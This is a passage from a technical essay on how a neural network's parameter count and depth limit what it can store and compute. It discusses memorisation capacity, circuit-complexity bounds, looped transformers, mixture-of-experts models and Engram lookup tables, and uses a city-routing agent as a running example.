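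| Transformer of Ruoss and colleagues | about 1.1 GB | about 30 forward passes | 8,864 days of engine time, plus training |

The tables play perfectly but cover only the last part of some games. The transformer handles any position, but Ruoss and colleagues call it impractically slow and expect it to do poorly in computer tournaments that limit computation. A model can therefore be slow even without search. An engine with a small evaluation network can examine very many positions in the time a big network needs for one move.

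The same tournament allows a rough comparison of two uses for extra computation: a larger network and more search. Increasing the transformer from 9 million to 270 million parameters raised its rating by 274 points, and required 30 times as much storage and about 30 times as much arithmetic per pass. Leela's rating rose by 440 points, from 2418 when it only compared the positions after each legal move to 2858 when it ran 400 simulations of Monte Carlo tree search. This required roughly 13 times as many network evaluations but no extra parameters. AlphaZero, an earlier program by DeepMind, gained 478 points in the same way.

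These programs differ in their training and inputs, so the comparison is only approximate. But it suggests that a chess program with a good evaluation network should use spare time for search before using more storage for a larger network. This does not apply if the program has time for only one pass through the network, because all the calculation must then fit within the network's layers.

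## What a fixed number of parameters and a fixed depth allow a neural network

A neural network's designers limit both its space and its time before training, when they choose the number of parameters and layers. The parameters are the network's long-term storage, so their number caps its description length. Each layer works on the results of the one below it, so the number of layers caps how many sequential steps a forward pass can take. The thousands of units within a layer work in parallel, so a wider layer does more computation without adding sequential steps. Training is the network's precomputation, which sets the values of the parameters but cannot add parameters or layers.

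### How much a parameter stores

*MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) gives a short counting argument for the most a network could store. If each of W parameters takes up b bits, the network has at most 2^(bW) different settings. If K questions can each have any of V answers, there are V^K possible sets of facts. A network that can learn any of these sets needs a separate setting for each, so

bW ≥ K log₂ V.

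The city's full table answers K = 10⁸ questions, each with one of V = 4 directions. If the directions could be anything, the network would need at least 2 × 10⁸ bits to store them, or 12.5 million parameters of 16 bits each. But the city's directions all follow from the map, whose 19,800 bits would fit in 1,238 such parameters.

Trained networks store much less than this maximum. To measure how much, researchers need facts with no pattern, because a network could otherwise work out some answers instead of storing them. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented between 10,000 and 10 million people with random birth dates, birthplaces, universities, subjects and employers, and trained transformers on their biographies. Each person's details amount to 47.6 bits, not counting the name. They calculated the fewest bits that any system would have to store to be as accurate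 as the trained network, based on the probabilities it gave to the right names and details, and divided that by the number of parameters.

When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the best networks stored about 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. This held for networks with one million to half a billion parameters, almost regardless of depth or width. When each fact appeared only 100 times, the best networks stored about 1 bit per parameter. Rounding the trained parameters to 8 bits did not reduce capacity, so at 2 bits per parameter, facts can take up a quarter of a network's storage. Rounding to 4 bits reduced capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter.

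Allen-Zhu and Li also tested networks that divide their parameters among 32 "experts" and use only some of the experts at a time. These networks used 8.8% of their parameters in each pass, but their capacity was lower by a factor of only 1.3. In this respect they resemble a lookup table, which also stores far more than it uses for any one answer.

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured the capacity of transformers by training them on random strings. Each string had 64 tokens, with 2,048 possible tokens at each position, and so contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. The better a network predicts the strings, the fewer bits are needed to encode them, and the bits saved are the amount it has memorised. As the number of strings grew, this amount rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A network with 6.86 million parameters stopped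 at about 25 million bits, enough for about 36,000 strings. Doubling the precision of each parameter from 16 to 32 bits raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

The two teams measured slightly different things. Morris and colleagues counted every token, while Allen-Zhu and Li counted only names and personal details, although their networks also had to learn how to phrase a biography. The amount of training also differed. Each of Morris and colleagues' runs used about two billion strings, so each string appeared about 57,000 times when the training set had 36,000 strings, but only about 256 times when it had eight million. On the set of eight million, one network memorised 2.0 million bits, compared with about 3.6 million on smaller sets. It is unclear how much each difference contributes to the gap between 2 and 3.6 bits per parameter.

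*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the two results into a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter, but other setups can fall outside it. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) measured 0.785 bits per parameter in small two-layer transformers that memorised random labels.

At 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter, memorising the city's full table would take 56 million to 100 million parameters. Storing the map would take 5,500 to 9,900 parameters, plus however many the network needs to search it.

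These figures also strengthen the length argument for the chess transformer of Ruoss and colleagues. At 3.6 bits per parameter, its 270 million parameters could memorise only about 120 megabytes. In a table of preferred moves for all the training positions, the moves alone would take about 330 megabytes, so the network probably didn't store them all separately, even though the table would physically fit in its parameters. The capacity figure comes from different data and a different training procedure, so this is not a proof.

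A recent experiment seems to contradict the idea of a fixed capacity per parameter. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) looked for the narrowest one-layer transformer that could learn N random facts perfectly. They tuned the training extensively and allowed up to 40,000 exposures to each fact. Across 11 sets, ranging from 45 to 49,920 facts, the necessary width grew only with the logarithm of N. They attribute the less favourable results of earlier work to short training and limited tuning.

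However, a transformer also has an embedding table, which holds a list of numbers for every entity and relation in the facts. This table grew because the number of entities grew with the number of facts. The counting bound still applies to the whole network, even though the number of parameters outside the table grew very slowly.

A theorem by Kajitsuka and Sato, which Basareh and colleagues cite, shows that √N parameters are enough to memorise N facts, ignoring logarithmic factors. For 10⁸ yes-or-no facts, that is only 10,000 parameters, but the bound above implies that each would have to hold about 10,000 bits.

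Basareh and colleagues also tried data in which some facts followed from others. For instance, if one person is another's sibling, the reverse is also true. The transformers used such regularities to store the facts in less space, so they could learn larger sets.

### When the data no longer fit

Morris and colleagues then trained networks on real text, where sentences share patterns and a network can do more than memorise. When the training set was small enough, the networks memorised it. As the amount of information in the training set approached what a network could store, its predictions for new text got worse. Once the training set exceeded that limit, the network memorised less about individual passages and predicted new text better. Researchers call this pattern, in which error falls, rises and falls again, "double descent".

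Morris and colleagues suggest, as one possible explanation, that a network without room to store passages separately has to share information between them. A map is attractive for the same reason when the city's table doesn't fit. After training on large sets, the networks could still complete some of the training passages word for word, but by then they were reproducing text through general patterns, since they completed passages they had never seen almost as often.

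Large language models train on far more text than they could memorise. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 trained on about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store 3.6 gigabytes, or about 1/2,000 of that text.

But a network can also learn a rule when it has more than enough capacity to memorise the training answers. Song and Ye trained small transformers on half of all possible questions in division modulo a prime number, which is division within a finite set of remainders, and tested them on the rest. Some networks learned to answer the unseen questions without any delay, even though their estimated capacity was well above what memorisation required.

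Song and Ye describe this as a race between memorising and finding the rule. To time memorisation by itself, they used random labels, which have no rule to find. The number of epochs (passes through the training data) was roughly

12.07 × e^(11.11f),

where f is the fraction of the network's capacity that the data would fill. Memorising takes about 37 epochs if the data would fill a tenth of the capacity, but over 3,000 if they would fill half. Memorising therefore becomes very slow long before the network is full, which gives training time to find the rule first. In larger networks, memorising was fast enough to come first, and the ability to answer new questions appeared later. This delay is known as grokking.

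For several primes, the smallest networks that did well on both training and new questions were, by Song and Ye's estimate, slightly too small to memorise the training answers. They must have learned something more compact than a lookup table of those answers.

The amount of data matters as well as the network's capacity to store it. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026), which also studies small networks on modular arithmetic, found that doubling the data cut the time before the network shifted from memorizing to generalizing by about three quarters. Doubling the paper's measure of network capacity cut it by only 17%. The fitted formula leaves 27% of the variation unexplained, and the results may differ for transformers. Still, both experiments suggest that a shortage of storage is only one of the factors that can lead a network to learn a rule instead of memorizing.

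### What a fixed number of layers can compute

The theory of shallow networks uses a class of circuits called TC⁰. These circuits consist mainly of threshold gates, which output 1 if enough of their inputs are 1. A gate can have any number of inputs, so a single gate can take a majority vote among a million bits. As the input gets longer, the number of gates may grow as some fixed power of its length, but the number of layers must stay the same. In 2023, Merrill and Sabharwal proved that these circuits can compute anything a standard transformer of fixed depth and limited numerical precision can compute in one pass.

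This definition limits both the number of parameters and the depth. A full lookup table for inputs of n bits is shallow, but its 2^n rows require too many parameters. A step-by-step simulation may need few gates, but it gets deeper as the number of steps grows.

A standard test case is graph connectivity, the problem of deciding whether any route leads from one junction to another on a map given as input. Theorists expect that TC⁰ circuits cannot solve this for maps of every size, but no one has proved it. A proof would establish that TC⁰ is smaller than NL, a class of problems that includes connectivity and requires very little working memory. No one has even ruled out that TC⁰ equals NC¹, the class of circuits with two-input gates and a depth that grows with the logarithm of the input length.

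The many AI proofs of 2026 have not settled this. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists a proof that L = RL = BPL, which means random choices do not help a computer with very little working memory, but it lists no separation of TC⁰ from these larger classes. In November, Anthropic proved VP ≠ VNP, a counterpart of P ≠ NP for circuits that add and multiply. Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that these circuits could be much weaker than ordinary ones and that the proof gives no technique for separating the traditional classes.

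Even a proof that TC⁰ is smaller than NL would not apply to a single city, because the theorems concern maps of unlimited size that are given as input. A network that serves only one city can store that city's map, or its whole lookup table, in its parameters.

### Shortcuts through many steps

A shallow network can get the right result without simulating every step. A finite automaton reads one symbol at a time, so it ordinarily takes T steps to process T symbols. Liu and colleagues (2022) proved in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* that a transformer can get the same result with far fewer than T layers.

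A network can track state across a sequence by treating each symbol as a small table that gives the next state for every current state. One layer can merge the tables of neighbouring symbols in pairs, all at the same time. The next layer merges the resulting tables in the same way, so after ten layers a single table covers 1,024 symbols.

A transformer can simulate some automata with even fewer layers. For example, the automaton that compares the agent's coordinates with the destination's reads pairs of binary digits until it finds the first pair that differs. A transformer can instead check every position at once, testing whether its two digits differ and all earlier pairs match. Only the first differing pair passes this test, and it determines the direction. This takes the same number of layers for ten digits as for a thousand.

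Liu and colleagues characterised shortcuts whose depth doesn't grow with T, using a theory that breaks automata into simpler parts, and found that ordinary training discovers shortcuts. Whether every automaton has a constant-depth shortcut is another open question. For example, tracking five cups while someone repeatedly swaps two of them is as hard as any problem in NC¹, so a constant number of layers would be enough only if TC⁰ = NC¹.

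More is possible if the depth can grow slowly with the size of the problem. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, proved that a transformer can solve connectivity on any map of n junctions with

18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers.

This construction needs 46 layers for 10,000 junctions and 58 for a million. It repeats the same two layers, so the extra depth requires no extra parameters, as in looped models. A 32-layer transformer of this design would handle 128 junctions, although another design might do better.

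This theorem does not depend on any conjecture, but claims that fewer layers would fail depend on unproven assumptions. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that NC¹ circuits, whose depth also grows logarithmically, cannot solve connectivity unless NC¹ = NL. Sanford and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, compare transformers to a group of computers that exchange messages in rounds. Their claim that connectivity needs about log n layers relies on the conjecture that such computers need about log n rounds to solve it.

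Training may also fail to find a suitable network even when one exists. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) cites work by Saparov and colleagues in which the task became harder for transformers to learn as the graphs grew.

### Crossing the city in one pass

Solving connectivity only means deciding whether a route exists, while the city agent needs the first move of a shortest one. Suppose again that no shortest route is longer than 200 moves. Searching outwards from the destination by one street per layer takes at least 198 layers, because opposite corners are at least 198 streets apart. A network with 40 layers searching this way could reach at most 3,281 of the 10,000 junctions and would have to guess for the rest. Graph neural networks have this limit because they pass information only between neighbours, but Sanford and colleagues show that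 transformers can solve connectivity more efficiently.

The network can instead double the distance it covers in each round. It starts with the pairs of junctions that are joined by an open street. Two junctions are at most two streets apart if some third junction is at most one street from both. Repeating this rule covers distances of up to four streets, then eight, and reaches 256 after eight rounds in total. If the network records the distance between two junctions instead of only whether they are within range, it can then choose an open street that leads one move closer to the destination.

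Reducing the depth this way requires far more width. Each round checks 10,000 possible midpoints for each of the 10⁸ pairs of junctions, so eight rounds take 8 × 10¹² checks, compared with about 2 × 10⁶ junction updates for spreading outwards from one destination. Doing this for every trip would be impractical in a city whose streets rarely change.

It makes more sense to do part of the work during training and store the results. The middle column of 100 junctions divides the city in two, and every route from the west side to the east side crosses it. Each half has its own dividing line, as does each quarter, and so on. Suppose the network stores, for each junction, its distance to every junction on the dividing lines of the regions that contain it. That is about 300 distances per junction, or 3 megabytes for the whole city at 8 bits per distance.

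A shortest route between two junctions always touches at least one dividing line that appears in both junctions' lists, so the network can find the route's length by adding up the matching distances and taking the smallest sum. It chooses a street by doing this for the neighbour at the end of each open street. A layer can compare many pairs of sums at once, so the calculation takes only a few layers. This is a version of the hub labels that Bast and colleagues tested on real roads.

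| Method | Stored data | Rounds in sequence | Work per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full table | 25 MB | a few | one lookup |
| Distances to dividing lines | 3 MB | a few | about 1,200 sums and 180,000 comparisons |
| Map, doubling the distance | 2.5 kB | 8 | 8 × 10¹² checks |
| Map, one street at a time | 2.5 kB | at least 198 | about 2 × 10⁶ updates |

At 2 bits per parameter, the stored distances would take about 12 million parameters and the full table 100 million. A network with 20 million parameters and 40 layers could hold the distances but not the table. It is too shallow to search outwards across the whole city, so it needs stored partial results or a shortcut to get every trip right in a single pass. The calculation shows only that such a solution would fit, not that training would find it.

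### Written steps and external files

A language model normally runs many passes, writing one token in each, and the next pass reads that token along with the earlier text. Writing out intermediate steps this way is called chain-of-thought reasoning. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* cites two theoretical papers that show it increases what transformers can compute.

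When a transformer writes out intermediate results, the number of steps it can perform in sequence is no longer limited by its depth. A new pass can read intermediate results from earlier passes, but each layer reads only what lower layers produced, so a result from the top layer can return to the bottom only as a written token. Once the model has written that token, it can use all its layers again for the next step.

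However, a token from a vocabulary of 65,536 carries at most 16 bits, only enough for the 14-bit number of one junction. A search that has spread 40 streets from its starting point may have 160 junctions on its outer edge, and the model would have to write them down one by one. If the model wrote down every junction it visited, a search for a distant destination could take 10,000 passes and produce about 17.5 kilobytes of notes.

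A model that writes out its steps can store the map instead of the table. At 2 bits per parameter, the map takes almost 100 million fewer parameters, but the model may need 10,000 passes per decision instead of one. An agent that has to act after a single pass therefore cannot use this method. Writing out steps also cannot supply facts that the model lacks. If the streets closed at random and neither the parameters nor the input contain the closures, the model cannot work out which streets are open, however long it reasons.

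An external file can supply those facts. If the full table is in a file, the parameters need only contain a procedure for turning a trip into a 27-bit address and reading the answer. The file can be as large as the disk allows, and its owner can correct an entry without retraining the network. If the file contains only the map, the network still has to search, which it can do by reading streets from the file and writing down the junctions it has visited. The network then acts like the processor of an ordinary computer, with the file as its storage and the text it writes as its working memory.

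When an agent consults files, its parameter count no longer caps its description length, because the files count too. An observer who counted only the parameters might mistake a small network with a 25-megabyte lookup table on disk for a compressed policy.

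## Experiments that change a network's storage or depth separately

Adding a layer to a neural network normally adds parameters too, so deeper networks also have more storage. To tell the two effects apart, researchers can run the same layers several times, which adds depth without adding parameters. They can also add parameters that the network uses only for some inputs, which adds storage with little extra computation. Or they can keep total storage and computation fixed and move part of the storage into a lookup table.

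### Running the same layers again

A looped network passes its input through a stack of layers, then feeds the output back into the same stack. Running six layers four times gives 24 sequential layers of computation with only six layers of parameters. In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a family of looped language models called Ouro and used much smaller networks to find out what the loops contribute.

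They first repeated the biography experiment of Allen-Zhu and Li, with 20,000 to 500,000 invented people and 1,000 exposures to each biography. The networks had between 1 million and 40 million parameters and ran their layers either once or four times. Looped and unlooped networks both stored about 2 bits per parameter. Looping could have raised this figure without exceeding the counting bound, so the bound did not guarantee the result.

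The second test needs few facts but many steps. The network reads an expression such as (a × b) + (c − d), with the operators written first, and must immediately give the remainder after division by 23. It cannot write down intermediate results. The only facts it needs are the tables for adding, subtracting and multiplying 23 numbers, or 1,587 entries in all. The percentages of correct answers, from the best of three runs, were:

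| Network | Layers in sequence | 10 operations | 16 operations | 24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, run once | 2 | 21.5 | 8.4 | 7.5 |
| 2 layers, run six times | 12 | 98.1 | 96.3 | 78.0 |
| 3 layers, run once | 3 | 75.4 | 29.8 | 11.0 |
| 3 layers, run four times | 12 | 97.9 | 95.8 | 92.2 |
| 6 layers, run once | 6 | 84.7 | 59.5 | 20.0 |
| 6 layers, run twice | 12 | 93.4 | 88.5 | 35.1 |
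| 12 layers, run once | 12 | 93.6 | 94.4 | 34.8 |

Looping always helped when the number of parameters stayed the same. Three layers run four times also did much better on the longest expressions than 12 different layers, which had four times as many parameters. The 12-layer network could have done the same computation by holding four copies of the three layers, so its lower score must come from training, not from a limit on what it can compute. Evaluating a long expression means repeating the same few operations, and shared layers probably make that repetition easier to learn.

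The third test requires both recalling facts and combining them in steps. Zhu and colleagues invented 500 people connected by 20 kinds of relation and asked questions that combine three facts, such as who is the teacher of the instructor of someone's adviser. They trained a six-layer network on between 2.5% and 25% of the 800,000 possible questions and tested it on 3,000 others. The more times the network looped through its layers, the fewer training questions it needed. With four loops, it also did better than an ordinary 24-layer network. This comparison is weak because in one setting the 24-layer network did no better than six layers run once, which Zhu and colleagues suspect was due to chance or insufficient tuning.

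The advantage probably arises because an ordinary network can use a fact only in the layer that stores it. Suppose layer five stores who A's instructor is, and layer three stores who that instructor's teacher is. By the time the network has identified the instructor, it has already passed layer three, so it needs another copy of the second fact in a later layer. A looped network runs layer three again on its next pass. Zhu and colleagues offer a similar conjecture.

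The city map raises the same problem. If a network searches outwards by one street per layer and each layer reads the streets from its own parameters, it needs 198 copies of the map, or about 490 kilobytes. A looped network needs one copy of 2.5 kilobytes. (An ordinary network could also manage with one copy if it passed the whole map along from layer to layer.)

Zhu and colleagues prove a related result for a network that stores part of a map in its parameters and receives the rest as input. Each loop doubles the distance covered, as in the eight-round method for crossing the city. A single looped layer can therefore determine which junctions are connected after 1 + ⌈log₂ D⌉ loops, where D is the length of the shortest route between the two connected junctions that are farthest apart. For the city, nine loops are enough. But the amount of calculation is as impractical as before, and the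 proof uses a simplified transformer, so it does not apply directly to Ouro.

### Ouro after one loop and after four

The full-size Ouro models have 1.4 billion and 2.6 billion parameters and run four loops. The smaller Ouro scored 82.4% on MATH500, a set of competition problems, while Alibaba's ordinary Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters scored 59.6%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, the smaller Ouro scored 67.4% and Qwen3 scored 73.2%. This pattern would fit loops improving reasoning but not storage. But the two models learned from different data, and Ouro's later training contained a lot of mathematics, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from looping.

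To separate reasoning from recall, Zhu and colleagues compared the 1.4-billion-parameter model's MMLU answers after one loop and after four. Accuracy rose from 31% to 79% in elementary mathematics, but only from 36% to 39% in "global facts". They think this supports their results on the small networks.

However, a model trained for four loops and stopped after one is a poor substitute for a model trained to run once. After one loop, Ouro scored 41% on MMLU overall, whereas an ordinary Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 61%. Stopping early probably skips computation that an ordinary network would have learned to do in its single pass.

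The pattern is also less clear in individual subjects. Accuracy doubled in high school psychology and in government and politics, which seem to depend heavily on recall, but rose only from 27% to 36% in abstract algebra. Accuracy in "moral scenarios", the subject with the smallest relative gain, stayed close to the 25% expected from guessing, so it provides little evidence about either ability.

### The same depth with fewer parameters

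It is fairer to train every network from scratch for the number of loops it will run. In *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026) kept the depth at 20 layers and varied how many of them shared parameters. The first two and last two layers never shared parameters. The 16 in between were either all different or consisted of a block of eight, four or two layers, run two, four or eight times respectively. At a given width, all the networks did about the same amount of arithmetic per token, but the looped ones had 61%, 41% or 31% as many parameters as the one without loops.

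In 116 training runs, the networks with more sharing had a higher loss, meaning they were worse at predicting the next token. Schwethelm and colleagues treat a block that runs r times as equivalent to r^φ different blocks. If φ were 1, repeating a block would work as well as using different blocks, and if it were 0, repeating a block would be useless. The best fit was 0.46, so a block that runs four times is equivalent to about 1.9 different blocks. For example, a looped network with 410 million parameters did about as well as an ordinary one with 580 million, but took as much computation to train as an ordinary one with a billion.

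Extra connections between loops raised φ to 0.65, and a common training shortcut that skips part of the learning for early loops lowered it to 0.38. Extra storage therefore helps even when depth and computation stay the same, but how much a loop helps compared with a new layer depends on the design and training.

Zhu and colleagues found the same disadvantage in their own smaller training runs. At equal depth, ordinary networks scored 2.5 to 3.9 percentage points higher than networks with four loops, averaged over six benchmarks. *CHASE* (2026) also found that looping improves prediction for a fixed number of parameters, but that deeper ordinary networks predict text best for a fixed amount of computation.

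It is less clear whether the disadvantage extends to reasoning. In *From Growing to Looping* (2026), looped networks typically did worse than ordinary ones of equal depth on knowledge and general language, but some did better on basic reasoning tasks. Schwethelm and colleagues found no consistent difference on such tasks or on mathematical word problems. They consider the question unresolved, and their networks may have been too small to show a difference.

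### More parameters with the same computation

Mixture-of-experts networks, such as some of Allen-Zhu and Li's, divide their parameters among experts. A small routing function selects a few experts for each token, so the network can gain storage without doing more work per token. The parameters it uses for a given token are called its active parameters.

Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture of Parrots*, compared mixture-of-experts networks with ordinary ones on a task that needs only storage and another that needs only computation. To test storage, they had the networks memorise phone books of random five-letter names and eight-digit numbers, and measured the largest phone book for which each network gave at least 90% of the numbers correctly. A mixture-of-experts network could memorise about as much as an ordinary network with the same total number of parameters, even when it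 used only two of its 64 experts at a time. One with 42 million active parameters memorised more than an ordinary network with ten times as many parameters.

For the computation task, the networks had to find shortest paths in random graphs of 50 points. The input listed every connection and each test graph was new, so the networks had no stored map to look up. Adding experts helped little, but accuracy improved when the networks were made wider, so that each layer could process more numbers at once.

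Jelassi and colleagues also prove a version of both results for one-layer networks. A layer that is too narrow cannot determine whether two points are connected through a third, however many experts it has, but a wide enough ordinary layer can. For memorising, experts reduce the computation needed. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, storing yes-or-no answers for 10⁸ random inputs, each made up of vectors of 100 numbers, takes about 10⁸ parameters in either kind of network. An ordinary network has to use all of them for every input, but one with 1,000 experts can use about 10⁵.

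Networks trained on 65 billion tokens of real text showed a similar pattern. With equal total parameters, mixture-of-experts networks matched ordinary ones on factual questions but did worse on common sense and mathematics. This comparison favours the ordinary networks because they do much more computation per token. When Jelassi and colleagues compared networks that predicted text equally well, the two kinds did about equally well on reasoning, and the mixture-of-experts networks did better on facts.

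Each experiment compared networks of the same depth, so the results show that storage cannot replace computation within a layer, but they do not measure the value of more layers.

Adding experts to a network seems to help reasoning more when the network is larger. In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained an ordinary network with 4.1 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts network with 26.7 billion on the same data. Each had 3.8 billion active parameters. The experts raised accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, from 33.0% to 48.8%, and raised it even more on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 35.5% to 58.4%. The paper did not test an ordinary network with 26.7 billion parameters, which might have done better still. The result suggests that school mathematics depends on a lot of stored material as well as calculation.

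### A lookup table inside the network

Cheng and colleagues at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and Peking University trained these networks to test Engram, a lookup table for phrases and names that often recur in text. An ordinary transformer uses several layers to recognise them each time they appear, which a table can do in one step.

At each position in the text, Engram uses the last two tokens and the last three tokens as lookup keys. Different spellings of the same word, such as "Apple" and "apple", count as one token. There are still about 10¹⁰ possible pairs and 10¹⁵ possible triples, far too many for each to have its own table row. Engram therefore uses hash functions to convert each key into row numbers, and unrelated phrases sometimes share a row. To limit the effect of this sharing, it uses eight hash functions for each key, each with its own table, and joins the 16 resulting rows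 into one list of numbers.

These numbers are parameters that the network learns during training, so a row is not a ready-made answer like a direction in the city's table. It is also the same wherever the phrase occurs, although the meaning of a phrase can depend on the rest of the text. A gate therefore controls how much of the retrieved information enters the network:

α = σ(h · k / √d).

The list h is the network's current state at that position, and k is a list calculated from the retrieved rows. Each contains d numbers. Both h and k are first scaled to a standard size, and the function σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. If h and k match well, α is close to 1 and most of the retrieved information gets through. Cheng and colleagues found that the gate tended to open at the end of fixed phrases and names, such as "By the way" and "the Milky Way".

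The network reads only a tiny part of the table for each token. *Pooling Engram Conditional Memory in Large Language Models using CXL* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that each token needs about 5 kilobytes from each of the two layers that use Engram. For a table of 5.7 billion parameters, that is roughly one parameter in a million.

Since the row numbers depend only on the text, the computer can fetch the rows from slower, cheaper memory while earlier layers are still running. Cheng and colleagues stored a table of 100 billion parameters in main memory, which reduced the network's speed by less than 3%. Ma and colleagues measured reductions of 7% to 9% on other hardware, whether the table was in the server's own memory or in a pool that several servers can share.

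### Dividing storage between experts and a table

To find out how large the table should be, Cheng and colleagues fixed the total number of parameters and the number active per token, then varied how the inactive parameters were split between experts and the table. The loss was lowest when the table received 20% to 25% of the inactive parameters, and rose on either side of that range. In networks with 9.9 billion parameters, the loss fell from 1.7248 without a table to 1.7109 near the best split. Even with 60% of the inactive parameters in the table, the network did about as well as with experts alone.

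The best share was similar in networks with 5.7 billion parameters, but all the networks had about ten times as many total parameters as active ones, so the best share may differ at other ratios. The general shape makes sense because a few phrases make up much of what people write. The first rows of the table save a lot of work, while later rows cover rarer phrases and take parameters away from experts that can respond to context.

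For the main comparison, Cheng and colleagues reduced the number of experts per layer from 72 to 55, not counting two that are always active, and gave the freed parameters to a table of 5.7 billion. Both networks had 26.7 billion parameters in total and 3.8 billion active ones. Their scores, in per cent, included:

| Test | Experts only | Experts and table |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (facts) | 48.8 | 50.7 |
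| PopQA (facts) | 19.2 | 19.4 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.4 | 60.4 |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 50.9 | 55.9 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 58.4 | 60.6 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 28.3 | 30.7 |

The gain was larger on BBH than on either test of factual knowledge, even though a table might seem most useful for facts. The experts that the table replaced could also store facts, as the phone-book experiment showed, so the exchange may have added little factual storage overall. Some of the smaller differences might disappear or reverse in another training run.

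### Does the table free layers for other work?

Cheng and colleagues argue that the table improves reasoning by leaving more layers free for it. They reproduce an earlier analysis of how a language model reads "Diana, Princess of Wales". In the first two layers, the model's state at the last word represents only the country. It represents the title by the fifth layer and Diana herself only in the sixth. With keys of at most three tokens, Engram can supply information about "Princess of Wales" straight away, but the network still has to connect the title to Diana.

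They tested the argument by comparing the two large networks' internal states at the last token of a name. The states in layer 5 of the network with the table were most similar to those in about layer 12 of the network without it. Separately, they converted the state after each layer into a prediction of the next token. The early layers' predictions were closer to the final prediction in the network with the table than in the network without it.

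This is good evidence that the table speeds up the recognition of names. But the comparison used only the ends of names, where a table of phrases should help most, so the network may not gain seven layers for every task. Similar internal states also don't guarantee that the network can carry out more steps afterwards. A more direct test would add a table to networks that solve the arithmetic problems above and check whether they can then handle longer expressions.

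Performance on long texts gives some indirect support. In one task, which requires following a chain of variables that each take their value from another, the network with the table scored 87.2% and the one without it scored 77.0%, even though Cheng and colleagues had matched the two for loss before training both on long texts. They attribute the difference to attention, the mechanism by which a transformer combines information from different positions. Because the table handles nearby words, more attention is available for distant ones. If this explanation is right, the higher score is not clear evidence of extra depth.

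Cheng and colleagues also switched the table off after training. The network kept only 29% to 44% of its scores on factual tests, but 81% to 93% on reading tests, where the answer is in the text. The factual scores overstate how much a network needs a table, because this one had learned to rely on it during training. Stopping Ouro after one loop is an unfair baseline for the same reason. On TriviaQA, 29% of the large network's score would be about 15%, while the network that never had a table scored 48.8%, so the table had mostly taken over facts that experts could have stored.

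None of these experiments shows whether the network contains a world model. A table that sees only the last three tokens can hardly be one by itself, since three tokens rarely identify the state of anything. After "turn left at", for instance, it returns the same rows in every city. The freed layers might track the situation and predict what each action would do, or they might apply learned shortcuts, and either could explain the higher benchmark scores.

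### Outside tests and later designs

*A Collision-Free Hot-Tier Extension for Engram-Style Conditional Memory* (Lin, 2026), an outside study, tested whether it does any harm when phrases share rows. It used perfect hash functions to give each of the 100,000 most common pairs and the 100,000 most common triples its own row, and stored a short fingerprint of each so that the program could recognise keys outside this set. With the same number of parameters, the loss was 4.480, compared with 4.481 for ordinary hashing, a difference far smaller than the variation between runs.

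Lin also found that the gate still favoured common phrases late in training, when the network was predicting worse after them than after rare ones. The gate may therefore limit the design more than lookup accuracy does. These networks had only 314 million parameters and trained on about 82 million tokens, so the result may not hold at DeepSeek's scale. Lin compared two kinds of table and did not test whether a table is better than none.

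*Does Engram Do Memory Retrieval in Autoregressive Image Generation?* (2026) adapted Engram to a network that generates images piece by piece, using small patches in place of phrases. Its tests included retrieving the wrong entries and training a network with a table of fixed random numbers. Most of the effect came from the extra pathway through the network, and the table's learned contents added only a little. Language may be different because exact phrases recur so often, but the study shows why a gain from adding a table does not prove that the network is looking anything up.

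Developers have adopted the design anyway. *Let the Gate Decide* (2026) describes Engram layers in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, at the same two positions as in the 27-billion-parameter experiment. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) describes a design that also combines hashed phrases with a gate, and reports that such tables add almost no computation per token. This adoption suggests that developers find the tables worthwhile, but it is not a controlled comparison.

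Other designs change what the table contains or how the network finds an entry. *FactorEngram* (2026) describes STEM, which looks up a list of numbers for the current token alone and uses it in place of part of a layer's calculation. *NGM* (2026) builds its entries from the lists of numbers the model already has for individual tokens, instead of training a separate table.

*Lngram* (2026) replaces the words in the address with short codes. To make a code, the program calculates several numbers from a latent vector, one of the network's internal lists of numbers, and records which of the results are positive. With K possible codes, there are only Kⁿ sequences of n codes, so if K is small, each sequence can have its own row. If the latent vectors also reflect earlier text, the same phrase could lead to different rows. The table would then be closer to a policy's lookup table, where the entry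 depends on the situation and not just on the last few words.

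## Tables, shortcuts and world models found inside trained networks

When a network has room for both a lookup table and a more compact solution, its size does not determine which one training will produce. To find out which one a network has learned, researchers examine how it computes its outputs, alter its internal activity and test it on unfamiliar cases.

### Addition on a clock face

Modular addition starts again from zero when it reaches a fixed number, the modulus. With a modulus of 113, 100 + 20 = 7, and there are 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs of numbers to add. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of these pairs and tested it on the rest.

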